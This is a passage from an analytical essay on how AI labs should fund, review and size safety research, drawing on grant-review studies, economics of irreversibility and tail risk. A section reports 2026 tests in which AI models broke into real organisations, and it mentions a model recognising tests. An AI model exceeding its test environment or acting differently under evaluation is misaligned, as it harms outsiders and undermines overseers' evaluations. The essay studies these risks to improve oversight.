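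Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study how directors extended, cut or ended projects. Directors responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects whose budget or timetable was cut were less likely to produce short-term results than uncut projects of about the same final size. This suggests that directors cut weaker projects. But a cut can also damage a good project, for instance if experienced staff leave, and the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

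There is also no comparison group of similar projects that ARPA-E funded and then left alone, so the evidence shows that a public agency can review its projects every quarter and act on what it learns, but not that doing so improves its research. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that ARPA-E could not yet point to a success on the scale of those credited to DARPA, the older defence agency it copied. Azoulay and Fuchs had been committee members for the National Academies' assessment, and their co-authors Goldstein and Kearney had been consultants, so these sources are not independent of one another.

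About 70 percent of ARPA-E projects had a change of director, and the National Academies found no sign that this harmed them. This suggests that a lab could have a project reviewed by someone who had no part in approving it, much like a venture firm that brings in a new investor at each round.

ARPA-E's directors also take more risks when they choose projects. About half of the projects they funded would have been rejected if the agency had ranked proposals by review score. Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to choose those that divided the reviewers. These choices had not led to worse results by 2015, although too few projects had been completed for a proper statistical test. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that bold selection and close management work best together. If they are right, a lab that funds only low-risk projects will gain little from reviewing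 them every quarter.

### Longer funding with fewer reviews

Frequent reviews can discourage research that fails several times before it works. The National Academies cite a theory by the economist Gustavo Manso, in which rewards for quick results and strict rules for ending projects suit researchers who are improving a known method. Researchers who are looking for a new method need a long time horizon and a funder who tolerates early failures.

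Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso tested this idea on biologists in 2011. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supports scientists for longer than the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually does and lets them change direction. NIH grants last three to five years, have more specific aims and end immediately if the agency doesn't renew them. According to MIT News, the economists studied 73 scientists who received HHMI support between 1993 and 1995, tracking their work until 2006. They compared this group with two groups of similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, 393 who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held special grants for highly promising projects. They counted how many of each group's papers were among the most cited 5 percent or 1 percent in their field, and checked whether the scientists began to use new keywords.

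The HHMI scientists published more high-impact papers. The blogger behind Nintil suspects that the effect is too large to be true, and notes that Azoulay himself is unsure whether the approach would work beyond a small elite. HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so it may have picked people who were about to do unusually well. It also gave them both longer funding and greater freedom, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

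According to Azoulay and colleagues, DARPA relied on broad calls and trusted researchers in the 1960s and 1990s, but emphasised strict go/no-go reviews in the mid-1970s and again from 2001 to 2008. During that last period, the share of its money that went to university researchers fell by half. Strict milestones may have driven some academics away, but DARPA was also deliberately moving towards applied work.

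This is an argument for safety labs to give a few researchers with strong records several years without a go/no-go review, though it is weaker than it would be in biology. A biologist's best paper counts just as much if it comes in the twelfth year rather than the second, but a lab may need a safety method for a model it trains next year. The 2011 study also measured success partly by citations, which are a poor guide to how much a safety project reduces risk.

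### How far expert reviewers agree

If two panels would reach opposite decisions about a project, whether it continues depends partly on which panel reviews it. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found that reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

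*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports how discussion changed agreement among reviewers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When reviewers worked alone, agreement was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Each panel had reached a shared view that other panels didn't hold, so anyone who observed only one meeting would have thought the process was much more reliable than it was.

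The disagreement came partly from the scoring. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the investigators as saying that individual reviewers were consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A well-worded milestone helps because it specifies in advance which weaknesses are serious enough for the work to fail.

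Agreement between reviewers has varied at other funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. But agreement on the EU's Marie Curie grants was generally very high, even before the reviewers met. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* suggests this may be partly because the proposals were so good.

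Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and found mostly small effects.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

The most useful experiment for milestone reviews took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, because its reviewers judge finished work instead of plans. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers sent about 10 percent of the papers submitted in 2021 to two separate committees, which didn't know about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 (23.0 percent) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out.

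The committees accepted 22.7 percent of these papers on average. If they had accepted a share $p$ of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on

$$2p(1-p)$$

of them, which is 35.1 percent. They did better than chance, but about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Being more selective makes this worse, as the results for different thresholds show.

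| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure for random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (only papers picked for talks or special attention) | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% (leaving out borderline acceptances) | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (the actual decisions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% (adding borderline rejections) | 42.7% | 65.6% |

A similar experiment in 2014 gave similar results. *The Review Lottery* (2026) adds some support from another conference, ICLR. It simulated two committees of three reviewers each and found about as much disagreement as NeurIPS had observed in 2021.

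High agreement among reviewers about weak work doesn't show that they can reliably spot the projects a lab ought to stop. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the weaker applications but on only 33 to 35 percent of the top ones, and greater expertise made no difference. Much of this gap may be due to chance, because random judgements agree more often on whichever category is larger. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, a paper rejected by one had an 85 percent chance of being rejected by the other, but committees deciding at random would have reached 77 percent because they reject most papers.

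The NeurIPS result allows a rough estimate of how much value inconsistent reviewing loses. Suppose there is a right decision for every project, and each panel independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two panels then disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so 23 percent disagreement means that each panel is wrong about 13 percent of the time. In the earlier worked example, where a project costs 10 and a good pilot makes staged funding worth 3.77 per project, panels that misread 13 percent of the pilots' results would reduce the gain to about 2.4. That is a serious loss, but staged funding would still be much better than funding every project in full. The panels' error rate may be higher than this estimate, because two panels that share a prejudice will agree and both be wrong.

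Adding reviewers helps if their errors are independent. If one reviewer's scores have an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ reviewers has a reliability of

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, three reviewers reach 0.56, and reaching 0.8 would take ten. Few labs can spare ten experts for every project each quarter. Labs could use three for routine reviews and bring in a second panel, which hasn't seen the first one's verdict, before a very expensive stage.

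Reviews can be informative even when reviewers disagree. The National Academies cite a study of funded NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact publications, after controlling for the researchers' track records. But they also cite a randomised experiment in which reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Adding reviewers won't remove this bias, so a lab should sometimes fund a project that only a minority of its reviewers strongly favour.

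### What carries over to safety research

Azoulay and colleagues think ARPA-style management works only where the goal can be broken into measurable parts. For instance, one ARPA-E programme supported electricity storage methods projected to cost \$100 per kilowatt-hour. They doubt the approach would suit the US BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure that understanding. Interpretability has the same difficulty if its goal is to understand AI models. The approach suits interpretability much better if the goal is to detect sabotage or predict how a model will behave after a change, which is one reason to write milestones about predictions.

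Safety research has no milestone that measures usefulness as well as price per kilowatt-hour does for batteries. A cheap battery is useful almost by definition, but a safety tool that passes every milestone may still prevent very little harm. Reviewers can judge $p$, whether the project reaches its technical aim, and with access to stronger models they can partly judge $q$, whether the method carries over. But they have little more evidence than anyone else for estimating $d$, how much risk a working method removes. A lab should therefore ask them about $d$ separately, so that their enthusiasm for good technical work doesn't inflate their estimate of how much it reduces risk.

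The evidence on disagreement probably overstates how often milestone reviewers would disagree. NeurIPS committees had to decide whether a paper belonged among the best quarter of very different papers, while a milestone panel decides whether one team did what it said it would. Reviewers should agree more often on the narrower question, but none of these studies tested that. A lab could test it by giving some of its projects to two panels, though collecting enough projects for a precise estimate would take time. If the panels disagreed on 9 of 40 projects, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 12 to 38 percent.

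Finding independent reviewers is harder in safety research than in energy. Many of the people who can judge a project on unreleased models work for the lab that owns the models or for a competitor, and others may want to work for one of them. Before the review, the lab has to arrange for outside reviewers to have time with the model and permission to criticise what they find.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

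Anthropic applies a form of milestone review to its own safety work. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's public list of safety goals. Some of the goals are easier to fail than others, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them.

So far, Anthropic says it has met its goal of "world-class" internal red-teaming, and it has postponed its "moonshot R&D" goal and stopped the routine check on its training data. A milestone panel could have made any of these decisions. Stopping the data check looks reasonable given its cost, but a panel might first have asked the company to plant some bad data to see whether the check could find it.

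A milestone that relies on a word like "world-class" is hard to fail. Comparing the automated system with bug-bounty entries made this milestone firmer, but an outside panel could also have tested directly whether the system was ready for more sophisticated attackers. For example, the system could have been required to find at least one type of attack that no bounty hunter had submitted and that an independent specialist considered useful to a capable attacker. The system would have failed if the specialist had already seen every attack it found.

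Outsiders can still assess the Roadmap to some extent, because Anthropic publishes some of its changes and reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments over time without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

### When a lab judges its own progress

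The main objection to milestone review in a lab is that the lab will judge its own work too leniently. Its managers chose the projects, its researchers know one another, and a finding that a safety method doesn't work may delay a product. Even honest researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, when the NeurIPS organisers asked authors how likely their papers were to be accepted, the median answer was about 70 percent, but the conference accepted about a quarter.

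Lenient reviews can do more damage than inconsistent ones. If the lab in the worked example lets half of the projects that fail their pilots continue, the expected gain falls from 3.77 to 0.89, well below the 2.4 that remained when panels made random errors 13 percent of the time. If it lets all of them continue, it loses 2 per project, the same as without a review process, despite having paid for one.

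AI companies have few internal defences against this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of 12 companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored highest, at 75 percent, under the policy it has since replaced. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, so some may do more in practice.

Outside reviewers are the most direct remedy, as long as the project team doesn't choose them and the lab can't drop them for an unwelcome verdict. It helps to appoint them for a fixed term and to require the lab to answer their report in writing. Some labs have begun to admit outside evaluators, who could take on this work. They would still depend on the lab for information, so they should be able to pick experiments from the team's records and ask to see them repeated. Outsiders might hold a majority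 on the panel for a large project, but reviewing a random sample of decisions each quarter would be enough for two-week pilots.

Predictions written down beforehand make leniency easier to detect. Before each stage, the team and the reviewers would separately record their estimate of the chance that the milestone will be met. If a team keeps giving 80 percent and passes half the time, the panel should discount its next forecast. The record also helps to check the graders. If ten milestones each had an independent 70 percent chance of success, the chance of passing them all would be only 3 percent. A lab that reports passing all ten has either been very lucky, set easier milestones than it thought or graded them generously.

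The lab should also log every change to a milestone, with the date and the reason. The National Academies wanted to know whether changing milestones improved ARPA-E's projects, but the agency hadn't systematically recorded why it changed the milestones.

Labs have a legal reason to prefer vague wording. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53, large developers can be fined up to \$1 million for each violation of their own safety frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A lab that put precise milestones into its framework might expose itself to fines that a vaguer competitor would avoid. Research milestones should therefore go in a separate document, so that the lab can report missing one without admitting a violation.

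When a lab stops a project, it should publish its reasons, including what the team tried and what result would have changed the decision. Google DeepMind did much of this when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and other teams could use the account to reconsider their own projects. A lab may have a good reason to delay publication if the failed method still protects a model in use. In that case, it could tell other labs privately at once and publish the details after replacing the safeguard.

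## When a failed project can cost far more than its budget

Venture investors can lose no more than their stake, because the law doesn't normally make shareholders pay for harm their company causes. A lab that relies on a bad safety method has no such limit on its losses, and neither do the people its models could hurt.

The loss from a failed project can exceed its budget in four ways. The lab may trust a flawed method and use a dangerous model. The research may make models more capable. An experiment may harm people outside the lab, or a result may come too late to help with the model it was meant for.

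### Trusting a method that doesn't work

The earlier pilot example, with its expected gain of 3.77 per project, counted every failure as worth zero. But 18 of every 100 projects in that example pass the pilot even though they don't work. Suppose the lab finishes these projects, mistakenly declares 5 percent of them sound, and relies on those methods when it releases a model. If each such mistake costs $L$ on average, the expected loss for every project the lab starts is

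$$0.18 \times 0.05 \times L = 0.009L$$

The project no longer has an expected gain once $L$ exceeds about 419, or about 42 times its cost of 10. For a \$1 million project, the limit is about \$42 million. O'Brien and colleagues put the threshold for severe harm at \$10 billion, more than 200 times as much.

Because $L$ is an average, a lab can't easily learn it from experience. Suppose that 99 of every 100 mistakes cost only 10, and the other costs 100,000. The average is then about 1,010, which turns the gain of 3.77 into a loss of about 5.3. A lab that started 100 such projects a year would rely on a flawed method about once a year, but would suffer the large loss only about once a century, so its managers could work there for decades and conclude that false assurance does little harm.

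A final check can be worth more than the research itself. Out of 100 projects, the lab trusts an average of 9 methods that work and 0.9 that don't, so about one in eleven of its trusted methods is flawed. If $L$ is 1,000, the projects lose money on average. Suppose an independent team examines each method before the lab relies on it, catches four out of five flawed ones and never rejects a good one. Each project then gains an average of 1.97, before the cost of the team. The lab could spend up to about 20 on each examination, twice the cost of the whole project, and still expect a gain.

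All of this assumes that the method changed what the lab did. If the lab would have released the same model on the same day with the same safeguards anyway, the added loss is zero because the harm would have happened without the research. Let $u$ be the chance that the lab would have done so. The expected added loss is $0.009(1-u)L$, and if $u$ is 90 percent, $L$ has to reach about 4,190 to cancel the gain.

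False assurance is therefore most dangerous at a cautious lab, which would otherwise have held the model back, whereas a reckless lab would have released it anyway. But a reassuring result may lead even a reckless lab to switch off a working monitor, give the model access to more customers' systems, or cancel another team's work on the same problem. Before funding a project, a lab should write down what it would do with its models if the project didn't exist, because it can't estimate $u$ otherwise.

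### Making models more able

A capability spillover can make a safety project a net loss even if its method works. Suppose a project with a budget of 10 also speeds up AI development, so that a dangerous model arrives a week sooner. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1 million in the same units, and each extra month of preparation lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, losing a week adds about 230 to the expected loss, or 23 times the project's budget. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but the example shows that even a small speed-up can cause an expected loss much larger than the budget.

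Staged funding gives little protection here, because a lab that stops funding a project can't take back results it has already published. The lab could keep a result secret, but then other labs couldn't use the method to make their own models safer.

The best-known dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. This makes models better behaved and also more useful. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) summarises a defence of this work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that researchers may need to learn how to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai questions how much the later work depends on the earlier.

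Avoiding every possible spillover can also hold back useful research. One reader who commented on Dai's essay thinks that fear of advancing capabilities has kept people away from concrete ideas about alignment, and has held back good research more than it has slowed AI. Another thinks the opposite, but admits that it would be hard to study the question without bias. A funder can assess a project without settling that question by asking how soon someone else would have found the same result. If the answer is two weeks, the project probably hasn't brought a dangerous model forward by much more than that.

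### Harming outsiders during a test

Labs test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks so that they find out before criminals do. In 2026, models broke into real organisations during several of these tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists the disclosures. In July, OpenAI said that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier. Later that month, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it declined to name. In August, Meta said that its Muse model had broken into another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. The outside firm Irregular ran that test. In September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

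Amodei described the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack as minimal. But a company that finds an intruder has to work out what the intruder saw or changed. The company pays for that work unless the lab compensates it, so a lab that looks only at its testing budget will miss the cost.

Claude's three victims in 141,000 runs work out to about one per 47,000. At that rate, a lab that ran 1,000 tests would have only a 2 percent chance of harming anyone, so it would probably think its precautions were fine. If each break-in cost the victim \$1 million, an invented figure, outsiders would lose an average of about \$21 per run. Chen and colleagues paid roughly \$4 an hour for an AI agent, so outsiders could easily lose more on a cheap test than the lab spends on it.

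In these cases a lab can't excuse the harm by arguing that it would have released the model anyway, because the test itself caused the break-in. The incidents did have one benefit, as calls for a more cautious approach to AI have since gained support, according to KTVU. But a properly isolated test could have revealed much the same abilities without any victims.

Victims may also struggle to find out who is responsible. Google disclosed its three cases four months after they happened, following an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. In late September, AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce noticed that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. A lab that doesn't expect anyone to trace harm to it has too little reason to pay for isolation. Before the first run, someone outside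 the testing team should confirm that the model can't reach the internet. The lab should also promise in advance to notify and compensate anyone it harms.

### Finishing too late

A project whose result comes too late wastes both the money spent on it and the chance to fund something else. Suppose two projects each cost 10. One takes 18 months and has a 50 percent chance of working, while the other takes six months and has a 20 percent chance. The lab thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the dangerous model is more than six months away and a 30 percent chance that it is more than 18 months away. The quick project has an 18 percent chance of producing a working method in time, and the slow one has a 15 percent chance. If a working method in time would be worth 10,000, choosing the slow project gives up 300 on average, which is thirty times its budget.

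The dates in such a calculation can change quickly. According to KTVU, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, largely because AI was helping with the work. If progress doubles in speed, a model that was 18 months away is nine months away. The slow project will not finish in time for that model unless the safety researchers also speed up.

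A lab can also delay a model to wait for the safety work. Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, and planned to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. By waiting, a lab gives up some revenue, which it can estimate fairly well, to avoid a loss whose size it doesn't know. But the delay applies only to that lab's models, and a competitor may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

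### Decisions that a lab can't reverse

Staged funding lets a lab stop a project before spending the rest of the money, but stopping doesn't undo a release. A lab can usually withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. But once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy.

Environmental economists have studied irreversible choices for decades. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefits of a development, and that the best policy will then generally restrict it to some extent. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with a piece of land whose owner can preserve or develop it in each of two periods. The owner can't restore the land after developing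 it, but by waiting can decide in the second period, after learning more about the benefits.

Let $B(1)$ be the second-period benefit of having developed the land, and $B(0)$ the benefit of having preserved it. The value of keeping the choice open is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{B(0), B(1)\}\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[B(0)],\, \mathbb{E}[B(1)]\}$$

The first term is what the owner can expect by choosing after learning which benefit is greater. The second is what they can expect by choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

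The same reasoning applies to publishing a model. Suppose a published model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that does 150 of damage in the second. Publishing now is worth $10 + 10 - 15 = 5$ on average, which is better than never publishing. But if the lab spends the first period finding out whether the flaw exists and then publishes only if it doesn't, the average value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A lab that compared only "publish now" with "never publish" would publish now and miss the additional 4 it could gain on average by waiting.

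The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that waiting has no value if nobody learns anything. In the example, a lab that waited without studying the model would gain nothing, because the model would still be too risky to publish in the second period. Even a test that never raises a false alarm has to catch at least 71 percent of flaws before waiting is better than publishing immediately. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on the research the lab does during it.

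The OECD also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation. But the value of keeping the choice open mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The same could be true of AI. If experts disagree about whether a flaw would cause damage of 150 or 150,000, their disagreement will matter more than the exact value of waiting.

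### Losses too rare to measure

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about how likely very unlikely disasters are is a reason to give them more weight in a calculation, rather than leave them out. He was writing about the climate, but his argument is quite general.

Let $Y$ be the growth in people's consumption from now to the distant future, on a logarithmic scale and after subtracting any damage. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have very little. In Weitzman's model, the amount that people today would give up to provide a guaranteed extra unit in the future is the average of

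$$M = \beta e^{-\eta Y}$$

where $\beta$ is a discount for the future and $\eta$ measures how strongly people dislike risk. If $Y$ follows a bell curve and economists know how wide the curve is, the average of $M$ is finite. But they don't know the width and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which makes very bad outcomes more likely than the bell curve suggests. With a known width, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the width is an estimate from ten observations, the chance is about 1 in 3,700.

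As outcomes get worse, $M$ grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks much more slowly. The average of $M$ is therefore infinite for any finite number of observations. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up everything they have to protect the future a little. Weitzman avoids this conclusion by capping the loss. The cap is similar to the value economists place on preventing a death, but applies to civilisation or the natural world. The answer then depends heavily on where he sets the cap.

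Ignoring rare losses can mislead an AI lab too. In the false-assurance example, a lab that ignored the one mistake in 100 that costs 100,000 would think $L$ was 10 and approve a project that loses money on average.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the infinite result needs very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, society should pay \$10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were $10^{-1,000,000}$. In practice, people accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

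The probability of extreme losses also has to shrink very slowly as the losses get larger. Nordhaus tested this using data on falls in economic output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that extreme falls were too rare to produce the infinite result unless people disliked risk more than economists normally observe.

That evidence is less reassuring for AI than for the climate. Economic history includes wars and revolutions but no event that killed everyone, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such an event is. When Nordhaus considered only falls of more than 70 percent, extreme falls also looked relatively more common, although the most extreme ones all came from Liberia. He lists "robotic enslavement" and asteroids among the rare events that deserve attention.

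His most useful point for funders is that a disaster can account for most of the expected loss without affecting the best decision. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids are irrelevant to the choice of policy. In the same way, a lab that justifies a safety project by the size of a catastrophe also has to show that the project would change the chance of one.

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis is appropriate. He suggests checking whether the decision changes as rarer events are included. For example, a building code might ban houses within 100 metres of a fault because of the worst earthquake expected in a century. If adding the worst earthquake in a thousand years barely changes the distance, the planners can stop there. If the distance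 keeps growing as they add rarer earthquakes, they have no stable answer. A lab could similarly recalculate a project's value with maximum losses of \$1 billion, \$100 billion and \$10 trillion. If the project is worth funding in all three cases, the lab can fund it without settling the argument about extreme losses.

### Many projects with one weak point

A lab might fund many projects to reduce the danger. Suppose it has ten safety methods, each with a 20 percent chance of failing when the lab needs it. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

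Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, such as that models behave in tests as they do in use. Let $s$ be the chance that this assumption is false, in which case every method fails. Let $x$ be the chance that each of $n$ methods fails for its own reasons when the assumption is true. The chance that they all fail is

$$s + (1-s)x^n$$

If $s$ is 10 percent and $x$ is about 11 percent, each method still has a 20 percent chance of failing, but the chance that all ten fail together is about 10 percent, a million times higher than before. Adding another hundred methods that rely on the same assumption would barely reduce that chance.

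An eleventh method that didn't rely on the assumption would halve the chance to 5 percent, even if it worked only half the time. A lab should therefore sometimes fund a project that looks worse than the alternatives if it would fail for different reasons.

Weitzman averaged the upper estimates from 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus objected that this is right only if the studies are perfectly correlated, for instance because they all used the same data. If they are partly independent, combining them should narrow the range. A lab is more likely to make the opposite mistake and treat ten results as ten separate reasons for confidence when they all came from one model or one benchmark. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at recognising tests, any safety method that researchers judged by those tests could have looked more effective.

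A lab can find shared assumptions by asking each team what discovery would make its method useless. If several teams give the same answer, the lab should test that assumption before it pays for more methods. It should also ask which methods its competitors use, because a flaw in a popular method would affect several labs' models at once.

### Solving the problems that people can see

Successful research might also do harm by removing a lab's reason to wait. Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow a model's release while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may allow the release without a solution. If researchers solve the legible problems faster, the release happens sooner and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible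 problems has little value or even does harm, at least for existential risk, but that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Dai gives examples in a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research. Another is people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

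The argument depends on how likely a lab is to delay release until it has solved the problems it can see. Suppose a model has one visible problem and one hidden one, and researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of finding and solving the hidden one. If the lab waits five years to solve the visible problem, there is a 59 percent chance that the hidden one is still unsolved at release. If extra funding cuts the wait to four years, the chance rises to 66 percent. If an unsolved hidden problem causes a catastrophe one time in ten, the faster research has raised the risk of catastrophe by about 0.66 percentage points.

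But suppose the lab would have released the model after four years anyway, and the visible problem, if unsolved, had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The research then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. With these numbers, the research does more harm than good only if there was more than a 75 percent chance that the lab would have waited.

One commenter on Dai's essay doubts that decision-makers would wait. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a \$200 million contract with the company. Labs do sometimes wait, though. More recently, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and Anthropic delayed its training. But a six-week delay is much shorter than the year in the example and leaves much less time to find hidden problems.

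Other readers point out that a problem can be partly legible, so work on it may help more people understand it. Some problems may also be obscure because they aren't very important, in which case following Dai's advice would put scarce researchers on the wrong problems. These are good reasons not to abandon visible problems. Dai's argument is more convincing as a reason to set aside some money for finding hidden problems and demonstrating them to the people who approve releases.

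Safety research may also achieve less than expected because other people respond by doing less of it. Labs have commercial reasons to do some of this work anyway. Suppose a charity spends \$10 million on a safety tool, and labs cut their own spending on the same problem by \$8 million. Total spending rises by only \$2 million, and the labs can use the savings to make models more capable. The same can happen if one lab publishes a method and its competitors stop developing their own.

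Small incidents may produce a similar effect. The attack on Hugging Face gave companies stronger reasons to invest in safety. If better safeguards prevent such incidents, managers and governments may worry less and cut back until the incidents return. Safety would then settle at a level that individual projects don't change much. On this view, funders should prefer work that labs wouldn't do anyway and that has little effect on small incidents, such as ambitious research on aligning much stronger models.

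That preference is sensible, but it doesn't justify letting small incidents happen. Nobody can guarantee that an incident will stay small, and its victims have no choice about serving as a warning. The equilibrium would also break down once models could take control from people, because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to respond. Labs also may not cut their spending by as much as others add, and a funder can ask them what they had already planned to do.

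### The cost of funding nothing

Refusing to fund safety research doesn't limit a lab's losses either, because the catastrophe that the research might have prevented can still happen.

The false-assurance calculation left this out. It kept the value of a success at 80 while the loss from a mistake grew. But if a success is valuable because it helps to prevent a catastrophe, it becomes more valuable as the catastrophe gets worse. Let $D$ be the damage from a catastrophe, $d$ the amount by which a working method lowers its chance, and $m$ the amount by which trusting a flawed method raises it. In the pilot example, the expected gain per project becomes

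$$0.09\,dD - 0.009\,mD - 3.43$$

where 3.43 is the lab's average spending per project. Working methods are ten times as common as flawed ones that the lab trusts. If $D$ is very large, the spending hardly matters, and the project is worthwhile unless a flawed method raises the chance of catastrophe at least ten times as much as a working one lowers it. Spillovers and harm to outsiders would reduce the gain further.

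The ratio of ten to one depends on what share of the ideas would work. In the earlier example of cheap pilots, only one in 100 would. If the lab tested 1,000 of those ideas, finished every one that passed a single pilot and again judged 5 percent of the finished failures to be sound, it would end up trusting 9 methods that worked and about 10 that didn't. With the second, independent pilot, it would trust about 8 that worked and 2 that didn't.

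Postponing the research can also have irreversible effects. The OECD points out that a government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and that may also be impossible to reverse. Similarly, a lab that postpones safety research until its value is clearer may release several models before the research begins.

A lab that worries about false assurance should therefore consider a stricter final check before it cancels the research. In the example with $L$ at 1,000, the check turned an expected loss into an expected gain. Cancelling the project would have avoided the loss but given up every method that worked.

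## How large the safety budget should be when its effect is unknown

A lab that has found good safety projects still has to decide how many to fund. In principle, it should keep adding money, staff and compute until the next unit would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. To do this, the lab has to know how much it spends now and how much risk more spending would remove. Outsiders have only rough estimates of current spending, and nobody has measured how much risk that spending removes.

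### What labs spend now

In March 2026, a column in Mint reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. The labs had declined to give the columnist figures, so Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. The firm defined safety broadly, including security and users' mental health as well as alignment, and counted even bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts.

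OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said that the estimates were too low, but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its safety staff was far too low because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. This is plausible, since an engineer who spends half the week making a model harder to misuse may not have "safety" in their job title. But even if the four labs had three times as many safety staff as estimated, only about a tenth of their employees would work on safety.

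Anthropic has since moved more people to this work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already reassigned dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. When it delayed training its next model in November 2026, it said it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. That is a big change for a company where Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff. Some of the reassigned staff will secure the company's own systems, which is useful but isn't research.

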